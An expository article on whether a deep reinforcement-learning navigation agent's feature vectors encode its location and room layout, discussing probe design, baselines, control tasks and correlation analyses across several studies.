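# What a Deep Reinforcement-Learning Navigation Agent Stores About the Layout of a Room

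## The agent, its task and its feature vectors

A navigation agent is a program that steers a camera through a real or simulated building towards a goal. Many such programs build a map while they move and then plan a route on it. An agent trained with deep reinforcement learning can navigate without such a map. Its neural network takes in camera images and outputs movements, and it receives a reward when the movements end at the goal. Over millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that the reward comes sooner. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Experiments are needed to find out what these vectors contain about the scene layout, meaning where the walls, the free floor and the objects are, because the training does not explicitly require the network to store this information.

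Much of the work on this question goes back to an agent from *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2016). The agent is a network trained to move its camera to the position and direction from which a given photograph was taken, and several later agents built on the method. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) compared the trained network's feature vectors with the rooms it had learned to navigate. They found that a decoder, a separate model trained to predict location from the vectors, could recover the agent's position, but that the arrangement of the vectors depended far more on the goal and the camera's direction.

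### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a state (here the camera's view together with the goal), picks an action from a fixed set, and gets back a number, the reward, along with the next state. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose training method Zhu and colleagues adapted, write the quantity that the agent should maximise as the return,

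$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is the sum of all rewards from time t onward. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy.

An actor-critic agent learns both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of value, called the critic. After a few steps the algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the critic's prediction. If the return was higher, the algorithm changes the network's weights to make the action more probable in that state, and if it was lower, less probable. In symbols, the weights move along the gradient of log π(a|s), scaled by the difference R − V(s), while the critic's estimate moves towards the return. Mnih and colleagues ran many copies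 of the agent in parallel, all updating one shared set of weights, and named the method A3C. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still presents it as one of two well-known actor-critic methods. In Mnih and colleagues' networks, the actor and the critic shared every layer except the last, so the feature vector just below the two outputs has to serve both.

These formulas contain no term for position, walls or distance. The training signal is one number per step. Any spatial knowledge in the network develops either because it helped to raise that number or as a by-product of something else that did.

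### The task

Zhu and colleagues built their own simulator, AI2-THOR, which connects the Unity 3D game engine to a deep-learning library. Artists modelled its 32 rooms (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms) on reference images, and each room contains 68 objects on average. The agent can step forward or backward by 0.5 m, or turn left or right by 90 degrees. Steps and turns both include a little random noise, but the room is in effect a grid of standing points with four viewing directions at each.

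A pose is the camera's location together with its orientation, the direction in which it points. The goal is also a pose, but the agent receives it only as a goal image, the picture its own camera would record there. The agent gets no coordinates for the goal or for itself. A context is one combination of location, camera orientation and goal image. In the bathroom that Muryy and colleagues examined most closely, the camera could occupy 45 locations. With four orientations and five goals, there are 20 contexts per location, or 900 for the room.

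The agent receives a reward of 10 on arrival and a penalty of 0.01 for every step. Ignoring the discount, an agent that will need n more steps can expect a return of about 10 − 0.01n. By learning to predict this return, the critic in effect learns to estimate how many steps remain under the current policy. This requires one piece of spatial information, the length of the agent's path to the current goal, and that single number is not enough to reconstruct the layout of the room.

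The episode ends automatically when the agent reaches the goal pose, so the agent never has to recognise that it has arrived. Later versions of the task are stricter. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), an episode succeeds only if the agent issues a stop command within 1 m of the goal and within 1,000 steps. The agents in that paper also have a recurrent memory, a vector that the network updates at every step, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agent has only its last four camera frames.

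### One view through the network

Each camera frame is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. It first passes through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zhu and colleagues removed the network's final classifying layer and froze the rest, so navigation training did not change it. The network outputs 2,048 numbers per frame. Four frames of recent history make 8,192 numbers, which carry some information about the agent's latest movements. The next layer projects these down to 512 numbers, called the observation embedding, which come from the camera alone.

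A second stream processes the goal image in the same way. The two streams are siamese, meaning they use identical weights, so the same input yields the same vector in either stream. The goal is a single picture with no history, so *Target Driven Visual Navigation with Distributed PPO*, a public code repository that trains the same kind of agent with a different algorithm, fills all four slots with copies of the goal's features. At the start of an episode, it also fills the camera stream's slots with copies of the first frame's features.

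The network then concatenates the two 512-number embeddings, and a fusion layer compresses the resulting 1,024 numbers to 512. From this layer on, every vector depends on both the view and the goal. These are called fused vectors, and each context has one at each layer (again taking the four-frame history as copies of one view). All rooms share the same weights up to the fusion layer. After it, each room has its own pair of fully connected layers, leading to four action probabilities from the actor and one value from the critic. Zhu and colleagues intended these scene-specific layers to capture what is specific to a room, such as its layout and the arrangement of its objects.

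A researcher can stop the computation at any stage and copy out the numbers:

| Where the vector comes from | Size | Does it depend on the goal image? | Did reward training shape it? | Weights serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 output | 2,048 per frame | No | No | All rooms |
| Siamese projection of the camera frames (observation embedding) | 512 | No | Yes | All rooms |
| Fusion layer (fused vector) | 512 | Yes | Yes | All rooms |
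| Last scene-specific layer before the outputs (fused vector) | 512 | Yes | Yes | One room |
| Outputs | 4 probabilities and 1 value | Yes | Yes | One room |

The choice of layer limits what a measurement can show. If someone swaps the goal image while the camera stays still, the observation embedding does not change, but a fused vector may change a great deal. Zhu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.62 between distances among observation embeddings and distances in the room, and inferred that the model had learned a rough map. Muryy and colleagues read the last scene-specific layer, whose output already depends on the goal. Views from different spots usually look different, so the 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 output may be enough to tell locations apart before the agent has received any reward.

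### How well it navigated

Zhu and colleagues trained the agent for 100 million frames with 100 parallel threads, each pursuing a different goal. At their reported speed of 1.25 hours per million frames, this would take about five days on one graphics card. They then tested the agent on 100 goals in 20 rooms, with ten random starting points for each goal and a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. It took 210.7 steps on average, compared with 17.6 for the shortest path and 2,744.3 for a random walk. Ordinary A3C agents, which had to learn each goal separately, took 723.5 steps in their better configuration.

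The average is hard to interpret because a few failures at the 10,000-step limit would dominate it. If 19 of the 1,000 test episodes had run to the limit and the rest had taken 21 steps, the average would have been almost the same. An agent that wandered moderately in every episode could also produce it. For goals outside the training set, Zhu and colleagues did find that the agent either arrived quickly or failed completely.

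The result is now of historical interest as a performance figure. The system in *AnyImageNav* (Deng, Yuan and Fang, 2026) reached the goal, which required stopping within 1 m of it, in 93.1% of episodes on Gibson, a standard set of indoor scenes. That system receives a depth image and its own exact pose at every step, and it builds a top-down map as it explores. The older agent remains useful for the present question because it had none of these aids.

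### What the architecture leaves open

With a map-building robot, there is little doubt about where spatial knowledge sits. The standard method is simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define its online form as the estimation of

$$p(x_t, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}),$$

the joint probability of the robot's current state x, which includes its pose, and a map m, given all sensor measurements z and all motion commands u so far. When the sensor is a camera, the front end of the system finds distinctive points in each image and matches them with points in earlier images. It discards matches that no camera movement could explain, and from the remainder it computes how the camera shifted and rotated. It also checks whether the present view belongs to a place the robot has visited before, since such a link allows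 the system to correct errors that have built up along the way. The back end then searches for the poses and the map that best fit all these constraints. An engineer who wants to know the robot's position looks it up in x, and the position of a landmark in m. Many current systems use learned components for parts of the job, but pose and map are still what the system computes.

No number in Zhu and colleagues' network has an assigned meaning of this sort. The network also cannot build a map during an episode, because it retains only four frames. Any other information it has about the room must have entered its weights during training, and this could have happened in several ways.

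Suppose a kitchen door is behind the camera, so the current image does not show it. The feature vector for this view might still vary with the door's distance and direction, because training adjusted the weights on many other views that did include the door. If so, someone could work out where the door is from the vector alone, and the vector would hold spatial knowledge in a fairly strong sense.

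Alternatively, the layout might be stored only in the scene-specific weights. The kitchen's branch could assign a high probability to turning left from one view and to moving forward from another. Together, these probabilities could fit the layout of the whole kitchen even though no single vector describes it. A study of individual vectors would then miss much of what the network has learned.

Alternatively, the network may store nothing about the room's layout. A table that lists one good action for each of the bathroom's 900 contexts would steer the agent perfectly without containing any distances or angles. The network is large enough to hold such a table, since the siamese projection alone, with 8,192 inputs and 512 outputs, has more than four million weights.

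Some of Zhu and colleagues' experiments bear on these alternatives. When they made all rooms share a single branch, the average path grew from 210.7 to 581.6 steps, and the network did worse than chance in a new room without retraining. They also reused the shared layers in four unfamiliar rooms and retrained only the scene-specific ones. The agent learned faster than it did from scratch, and faster still when the shared layers had been trained on more rooms. These results show that the branches hold something specific to each room, but they can't tell us whether it is the room's layout or just a table of good actions.

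Their test with new goals is some evidence against a pure table, which would have no entry for a goal image that wasn't in training. In ten of the largest rooms, they trained the agent on one, two, four or eight goals and then gave it new ones, between one and eight steps from the nearest trained goal. The agent reached the new goal in under 500 steps more often when it had trained on more goals and when the new goal was closer to a trained one. This would be expected if the network had learned something about how neighbouring places relate, but also if goals one step apart simply look alike, so that the habits for the old goal bring the agent close enough to reach the new one by chance.

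Muryy and colleagues also hold that one cannot tell from the architecture whether the network encodes things like the agent's position or the target's orientation, so they turned to measurement. For each pairing of view and goal, they saved the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its policy and value outputs, along with the agent's true coordinates and camera angle.

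## Reading location and orientation out of a vector

Researchers can use the saved vectors and coordinates to test whether the 512 numbers alone determine where the camera stood. They freeze the agent's weights and train a decoder, often called a probe.

### Training and scoring a decoder

Each training example pairs a feature vector $h_i$ with the true value $y_i$ that belongs to it, such as the camera's x and y coordinates. The decoder $g$ has weights $\phi$ of its own, and training adjusts them to make the mean squared error small:

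$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g_\phi(h_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

The researchers then run the decoder on vectors that they left out of its training. They may report the typical error in metres, or the score

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert g_\phi(h_i) - y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \bar{y} - y_i \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean location. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always answers with the mean location scores 0.

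A decoder can reach a high R² with only a coarse estimate of location. Suppose the locations fill a square room evenly, and a decoder can identify only which quarter of the room the camera is in. If it always outputs the centre of that quarter, its R² is 0.75. With ninths instead of quarters, its R² is 0.89. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found the same effect in language models, where a decoder can predict the latitude and longitude of a named place from the model's internal activations. For Llama-2-7B, the decoder's R² was 0.88, but predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gave 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between the decoded and the true latitude was only 0.35.

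The choice of test data affects what a decoder's score means. If a researcher splits the bathroom's 900 contexts at random, the training set will contain other vectors from the same spot as almost every test vector, and the decoder can succeed by recognising the spot. Even a linear decoder can do this, because it has 513 adjustable numbers for each coordinate, enough to fit almost any labels on about 500 training vectors. Researchers can prevent this by testing on locations left entirely out of the training set.

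Leaving out scattered locations is still a fairly mild test, because the decoder has been trained on neighbouring locations half a metre from each one. Barenholtz's decoders scored between 0.48 and 0.89 when the places left out of training were chosen at random, but below zero for every type of vector when whole continents were left out. The equivalent for a room would be to train the decoder at one end and test it at the other.

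Smaller choices in the procedure can also change the score. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a network that learns to predict upcoming images of a simple two-room arena, and decoded the agent's position from it. The R² values in Singh's training logs ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974. When Singh scored the same networks on identical frames with one procedure, the values differed by at most 0.0006.

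### The decoders of Muryy and colleagues

Muryy and colleagues used multilayer perceptrons, networks that alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. They describe a two-layer decoder for a single value such as the angle. For the coordinates or the orientation, they describe a three-layer decoder that branches into separate heads. They trained all the decoders on squared error with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at its usual settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸). They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage memorising.

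The position decoder had a learning rate of 0.00001 and no penalty on large weights. The angle decoder had a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight penalty of 0.04. The paper does not report the dropout rate or the layer widths.

Squared error is an awkward loss for angles. If the true angle is 10 degrees, a prediction of 350 is off by only 20 degrees, but the loss is calculated from a difference of 340. A common remedy is to predict the sine and cosine instead. Muryy and colleagues do not mention a remedy, so some of their orientation error may come from the loss function rather than the vectors.

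The room plans mark some camera locations for training and others for testing. This split appears to apply to the decoder. The agent learned by moving around the whole room, so it had presumably visited the test locations too.

The paper does not report the decoder's average error on single vectors from test locations. All its decoding scores are for the average of two vectors, so they test interpolation. The closest substitute is the orientation error for two vectors with the same camera orientation, since the correct answer is then that orientation, but even these two vectors may come from different locations. The paper also gives no baseline score for the same decoder on a simpler input. Its other evidence that location can be decoded is a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, in which the camera's distance from a reference point changes gradually along strips of points with the same orientation.

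### From "decodable" to "represented"

Muryy and colleagues conclude only that spatial information is present and that a decoder can extract it. It is tempting to go further and say that the agent represents its location. That argument needs four premises:

1. A decoder predicts the agent's location from its vectors, at locations left out of the decoder's training.
2. The decoder could not do this unless the vectors contained the location.
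3. The vectors contain the location because the agent learned to put it there.
4. The agent uses the location when it chooses its actions.

The test of the decoder is its score on held-out data. The published evidence that it would work for this agent is indirect, but results from similar networks make it very likely.

It does follow that the vectors contain the location, but only in a weak sense. Let $v$ be the camera's view and $I(y; h)$ the mutual information between location and vector, which measures how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the location. The network computes $h$ from the view and from a goal image that has no connection with where the agent stands, so

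$$I(y; h) \le I(y; v).$$

Processing a view cannot add information about location that the view lacked. The bathroom has 180 views, four at each location. If they all look different, each view determines its location, and so does any vector that keeps the views distinct. This would be true even if the network gave each view an arbitrary serial number. A table matching serial numbers to locations would decode the location perfectly, but only for the views it listed.

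The more informative matter is therefore how easily a decoder can extract the location, and whether navigation training made this easier.

### How much of the work the decoder does

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure a decoder's capacity to memorise. Their decoders received vectors from ELMo, a language network, and predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. Since the tags have no meaning, a decoder can only memorise them. A decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

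A linear decoder got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A decoder with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising. Dropout slightly lowered its selectivity, from 4.5 points to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights could also help. The position decoder of Muryy and colleagues was a multilayer network with dropout and no weight penalty, a combination that did poorly in these experiments.

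A researcher could run the same control in a room by giving each location a random pair of coordinates, shared by its 20 contexts, then training the decoder on some contexts and testing it on others from the same locations. If the decoder predicted the false coordinates as well as the true ones, success with the true ones would show only that the vectors differ enough to identify the 45 locations. This control is no use when whole locations are left out of training, because nothing could predict random coordinates for an unseen location. Leaving out locations already rules out pure memorising, but the decoder might still compute something substantial itself, such as a distance from the apparent size of the bathtub.

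In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks, pointing out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them as well as anything can. A decoder's control score may therefore depend not only on how flexible the decoder is but also on how easily the vectors identify each word or, for a room, each place.

A simpler precaution is to use a linear decoder, which computes $\hat{y} = Wh + b$. If it recovers the x coordinate at new locations, the vectors are ordered by x along some direction in the 512-dimensional space. Success with a nonlinear decoder supports only the weaker conclusion that vector and location are related in some regular, possibly complicated, way.

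This difference matters at the layer that Muryy and colleagues chose because the actor's four action scores and the critic's value are themselves linear functions of its 512 numbers. A linear decoder therefore extracts information in the same way as the agent's own outputs. If extracting location requires a nonlinear decoder, the outputs cannot extract the coordinates from this vector either, although earlier layers may have used them.

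A linear decoder can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong quantity to predict. In the best-known case, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained decoders to label each square black, white or empty from the model's activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nonlinear decoders did this accurately and linear ones poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that linear decoders then succeeded. Similarly, a linear decoder might fail to recover room coordinates from a navigation agent's vectors but still recover the position of the goal relative to the camera.

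### What was there before training

To tell whether the agent learned to put the location into its vectors, researchers must also run the same decoder on other inputs, with the same training and test locations, and compare the results.

| Input for comparison | What it shows if the agent's vector scores higher |
|---|---|
| None (always answer with the mean location) | The vector carries some information about location |
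| Raw pixels | Location is easier to extract from the vector than from the picture |
| Frozen ResNet-50 features | Reward training made location easier to extract than image-recognition training had |
| The agent's own layers with random weights | The learned weights matter, and not just the architecture |

The comparison with ResNet-50 is the most important for Zhu and colleagues' agent, because that network supplies everything the agent sees. Its features would probably do well. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love placed a camera at 289 grid points in a virtual laboratory and took 24 pictures at each, turning it 15 degrees at a time. They passed the pictures through object-recognition networks, including ResNet-50, and trained linear decoders on the views from 30% of the locations. At the remaining locations, the decoders predicted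 position, heading and distance to the nearest wall with much smaller errors than guesses made without the pictures. None of the networks had been trained to navigate. Versions with random weights also beat the guesses, though for one network, VGG-16, the random version did worse than the trained one.

eLife published the paper with its reviews. One reviewer suspected that the walls in this laboratory had unusually distinctive markings, which would make places easy to tell apart. Another argued that linear decoding from a large number of units is a weak test of spatial information, and that one has to show that the system under study does no better than the control, not just that a control exists. The three authors replied that linear decoding is standard practice in neuroscience and that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain.

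Navigation agents need a numerical comparison too. The results of Luo, Mok and Love mean that decoding should succeed in Zhu and colleagues' rooms even if reward training added nothing, though they do not show that it added nothing. Reward training could also have made location harder to extract, since the agent compresses its features to 512 numbers and mixes in the goal. The published analyses of the agent do not include the comparison that would show which happened.

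Where researchers have made such comparisons, the results vary. For Othello, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that nonlinear decoders had an error of 26.2% on a network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained one, so most of the improvement must come from training. For place names, Barenholtz used static word vectors as a baseline. These record which other words a word tends to occur with, without a network processing the name. They reached an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Vectors attached to the right place's Wikipedia article reached 0.79 on the places they covered.

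Barenholtz also reduced the language model's vectors to 300 dimensions to check whether their greater length alone explained its lead. Its scores hardly changed. A comparison between 2,048 ResNet features and a 512-number fused vector would need the same check.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 by 8 board. For each square, linear decoders used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. The smallest decoders had only 160 parameters. The same kind of decoder did far worse when trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input considerably improved the decoders trained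 on the raw board but helped those trained on activations very little. The agent's network had evidently already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board.

### Whether the agent uses it

Decoding information from a vector does not show that the agent uses it. In Singh's two-room arena, a linear decoder recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977, and it did about as well on versions of the network that had failed to learn to predict the next image. The best version reached 94% of goals 25 frames ahead, but only 26% of goals 100 frames ahead, even with a budget of 150 steps. Near-perfect information about position was therefore not enough for planning over the longer distance.

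In Zhu and colleagues' agent, only the policy and value outputs use the last 512 numbers, and the value has no effect on the agent's actions after training. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between four action scores, so they depend on the vector's position along at most three directions in the 512-dimensional space. A decoder that takes in all 512 numbers may find the location in directions that have no influence on the next action. The agent needs to act differently in different places, so some information about location must reach those three directions, but it could be as little as which action to take there.

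To go beyond this, a researcher has to change the vector and watch what the agent does. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues altered the activations that their decoders had identified as plans, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans. Muryy and colleagues did not intervene in this way.

### Pose and layout

Muryy and colleagues decoded only the agent's pose, which is separate from the layout of the scene. An agent could have its exact coordinates without any information about where the walls are, just as a satellite receiver can give a position without a map.

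A decoder for layout has to predict what is at places other than the agent's own. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built one for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that they had navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model receives the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. The decoder receives the model's activations $h$ from the end of the prompt, together with the coordinates of one queried cell, and classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid:

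$$\hat{c}(x, y) = \arg\max_{c} P(c \mid h, x, y)$$

Repeating this for every cell produces a map.

A two-layer nonlinear decoder labeled around 70% of cells correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. It found most agent and goal cells but also labeled several nearby cells as agent or goal. Its best single guess for either was less than two steps from the true cell on average, even on the largest grids. It recovered walls less well. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when the decoder used activations taken after the model had reasoned about its move. Arghal and colleagues describe the result as a coarse map that preserves roughly where the agent and the goal are.

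The linear decoder got only 39.1% on the 11 by 11 grids, and they take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. That conclusion is doubtful, because their linear decoder could not have recovered a maze's layout from any activations. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations plus a weighted sum of the query cell's coordinates, x and y. Moving the query one cell to the right therefore changes each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever the activations contain. The decoder can divide a grid along straight lines, but it cannot pick out the separate walls of a maze. The original Othello study avoided this problem by training a separate decoder for each of the 64 squares.

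The nonlinear result also needs a baseline, because the example grids in the prompts have walls along their edges, and a decoder could label some cells correctly from the coordinates alone. To test whether the decoded information affects the chosen move, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at all layers always did. The information at the layer they decoded was therefore not enough to determine the move.

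Their experiment depends on many different grids. In a single fixed room the layout never changes, so a decoder can learn it from the training labels without using the vector. Quantities that seem to describe the layout around the agent have a similar problem. Luo, Mok and Love decoded the distance to the nearest wall, but in their square enclosure that distance follows directly from the camera's position. A decoder that has learned the shape of the enclosure needs only the position from the vector.

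To test whether Zhu and colleagues' agent stores a room's layout, researchers would have to train the decoder on some rooms and test it on others. The layer that Muryy and colleagues read is unsuitable because it has separate weights for each room, so the same number may mean different things in different rooms. The fusion layer below it would be a better choice because all rooms share it. The simulator's 32 rooms are few for such a decoder, so researchers would probably also need to move the furniture and walls within each room to create enough different layouts.

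## Do distances between vectors follow distances in the room?

Even a linear decoder weights some of a vector's 512 numbers heavily and ignores others. Researchers can also leave out the decoder and test whether the unmodified vectors are closer together when their locations in the room are closer together. This property is called metric organisation.

To test for it, researchers compute two distances for every pair of contexts i and j, one between the feature vectors h and one between the locations y:

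$$D_{ij} = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert, \qquad d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two over all pairs,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(D, d)}{\operatorname{sd}(D)\,\operatorname{sd}(d)},$$

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if vector distance rises with room distance along a perfect straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

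Metric organisation is a stronger property than decodability. Suppose a corridor has five standing points 1 m apart, and a network gives them the vectors (1, 30), (2, 0), (3, 40), (4, 10) and (5, 20). The first number is the position in metres and the second is arbitrary. A linear decoder trained on the first, third and fifth points would place the other two exactly, so location is perfectly decodable even at points left out of training. But the distances between vectors depend mostly on the arbitrary number. The first two points are neighbours, yet their vectors are 30 apart, while the vectors for the two ends of the corridor are only 11 apart. Over all ten pairs of points, the correlation between vector distance and corridor distance is −0.49.

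If distances between vectors were exactly proportional to distances in the room, the vectors would form a scaled copy of the floor plan, and a linear decoder could recover the location from them. A decoder can also recover the location when the distances are not proportional. Neuroscientists similarly distinguish between what can be decoded from brain recordings and how the response patterns are arranged. According to *Representational geometry*, two classes of stimuli can be distinguishable under many different arrangements, but the arrangement matters for what a brain region can compute. With proportional distances, a navigation system could judge how far apart two places are by comparing their vectors directly, without a decoder.

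### Two measurements of the same agent

Zhu and colleagues tested this in a living room. They took observation embeddings from different locations, with the camera in each of its four orientations, and plotted them with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. The plot resembled the arrangement of the locations in the room. They then calculated a correlation of 0.62 between distances in the embedding space and distances in the room. From this they inferred that the model had learned a rough map of the room, and they concluded that it can localise itself on that map.

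Muryy and colleagues compared every pair of test contexts, using the fused vectors from the last scene-specific layer. The correlation between vector distance and room distance was 0.09 in the bathroom, 0.22 in the bedroom, 0.24 in the kitchen and 0.14 in the living room. With a hand-made vector of the angles between visible points, they got 0.99. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in vector distance that a linear trend with room distance accounts for. That share is 38% in Zhu and colleagues' result, but less than 1% in the bathroom and under 6% in the kitchen.

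Muryy and colleagues came close to the older figure only when they compared vectors with the same goal and the same camera orientation. The correlation for these pairs was 0.67 in the bathroom. They do not report it for the other rooms.

The disagreement is partly due to the choice of layer. Two fused vectors from the same position in the room can differ because of the goal, which cannot happen with observation embeddings.

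The two groups may also have compared different kinds of pairs. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they compared views across orientations or only views that face the same way. In a room with 45 locations and four orientations, only about a quarter of all pairs of views share an orientation. If they included pairs with different orientations, a correlation of 0.62 would be impressive, because the embedding would have to place a view of the sofa near a view of the opposite wall from the same spot. If they compared only views that face the same way, their measurement was similar to the one that gave 0.67.

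It is also unclear whether the correlation of 0.62 uses distances between the 512-number vectors or distances in the t-SNE drawing. The paper refers to "projected embeddings", but it uses "project" both for the step from image to embedding and for the t-SNE drawing. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together but may place distant groups almost anywhere, so if the distances came from the drawing, the correlation among the vectors themselves could be higher or lower.

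Zhu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but a significance test can only show that the correlation isn't zero, and the dispute is about how large it is and which pairs it covers. A standard test would also be unreliable here, because it assumes that the pairs are independent, and each vector appears in many pairs. A safer test shuffles the locations among the vectors many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high.

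The two papers' numbers can therefore both be correct. To find out how much each difference matters, a researcher would need to calculate four correlations in the same room, using all pairs and then only matched pairs for both observation embeddings and fused vectors. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### How mixing goals and orientations lowers the correlation

Even without those measurements, arithmetic shows how the same set of vectors could give both 0.67 and 0.09. In Glennerster's slides on the same analysis, *Links Between Reinforcement Learning and Human Representations of Space*, the bathroom plot has 16,110 test pairs. A set of n vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there must have been 180 vectors. They probably came from nine test locations with 20 contexts each. All 45 locations with four orientations and a single goal would also give 180, but the slides label the pairs as test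 data, and in the published paper the goal is part of each observation.

With nine locations, five goals and four orientations, the pairs divide as follows:

| What the two contexts have in common | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal and same orientation | 720 | 4.5% |
| Same goal, different orientation | 2,430 | 15.1% |
| Same orientation, different goal | 3,240 | 20.1% |
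| Different goal and different orientation | 9,720 | 60.3% |

Matched pairs make up less than 5% of all pairs. In more than twice as many pairs (1,710), both vectors come from the same location, and only the goal, the orientation or both differ. The room distance for these pairs is zero, so their vectors would be identical if distances between vectors perfectly followed distances in the room.

Now suppose that the distance between two vectors is a sum, D = w + c. The part w depends on the two locations in the way that distances between matched pairs do, and has a correlation of 0.67 with room distance. The part c comes from differences in goal and orientation, and is unrelated to w and to room distance. Adding c leaves the covariance with room distance unchanged but increases the spread of D, so the correlation over all pairs is

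$$r_{\text{all}} = 0.67 \times \frac{\operatorname{sd}(w)}{\operatorname{sd}(D)}.$$

For this to equal 0.09, the total spread must be 0.67/0.09, or about 7.4 times the spread among matched pairs. The ratio of variances is then about 55, so the location part makes up less than 2% of the total variance. These figures are illustrative, because Muryy and colleagues do not report the spreads. Their 0.67 may cover training locations as well as test locations.

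The simple sum probably exaggerates how much spread is needed. If a change of goal moves the vector at right angles to the direction in which a change of location moves it, the distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem:

$$D = \sqrt{w^2 + c^2}$$

Suppose the vectors for two locations are 0.1 apart when goal and orientation match, and those for another two are 0.3 apart. If a change of goal adds a perpendicular separation of 1, the distances become 1.005 and 1.044. The difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, although the vectors still contain all the information about location. If location differences shrank fivefold in every unmatched pair, a total spread in distance less than twice that of the matched pairs would be enough to lower the correlation to 0.09.

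On either calculation, vectors that share a goal and an orientation could still have a clear spatial order despite the low correlation. The low correlation does rule out the simplest kind of map, in which each place has its own region of the vector space regardless of the agent's goal and orientation. Goal and orientation add so much variation partly because the network receives both as inputs and the correct action depends on both.

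The agent's decisions could depend heavily on location despite the low correlation. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify inputs by two unrelated features, one easy to compute (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, but in the layer just below the outputs the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. Distances between vectors in that layer would mainly reflect the easy feature, even though the network depended equally on both. Muryy and colleagues also measured the layer just below the outputs, so location could account for little of the variance there and still affect every action.

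### Nearby places or similar pictures

The correlation of 0.67 among matched pairs is substantial, but it may not come from a map. Two cameras half a metre apart and facing the same way record similar pictures, so if a network only gave similar vectors to similar pictures, the distances between its vectors for these pairs would still partly follow distances in the room.

Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, tried to separate the effect of visual similarity from that of physical proximity. They trained one network to predict the next image as an agent walked through a world built in the video game Minecraft. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a single image, and so has no information about which images follow each other. In one environment, a circular corridor with two identical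 red rooms, the correlation between vector distance and physical distance was 0.827 for the predicting network and 0.288 for the autoencoder, which mapped both red rooms to the same location.

The autoencoder could not have done better in the red rooms, because it computes its vector from a single image. The predicting network can tell the rooms apart because it receives a sequence of past images. Zhu and colleagues' agent receives only four frames, so it would have the same difficulty as the autoencoder if it had been standing still or if its earlier frames were also identical in the two places.

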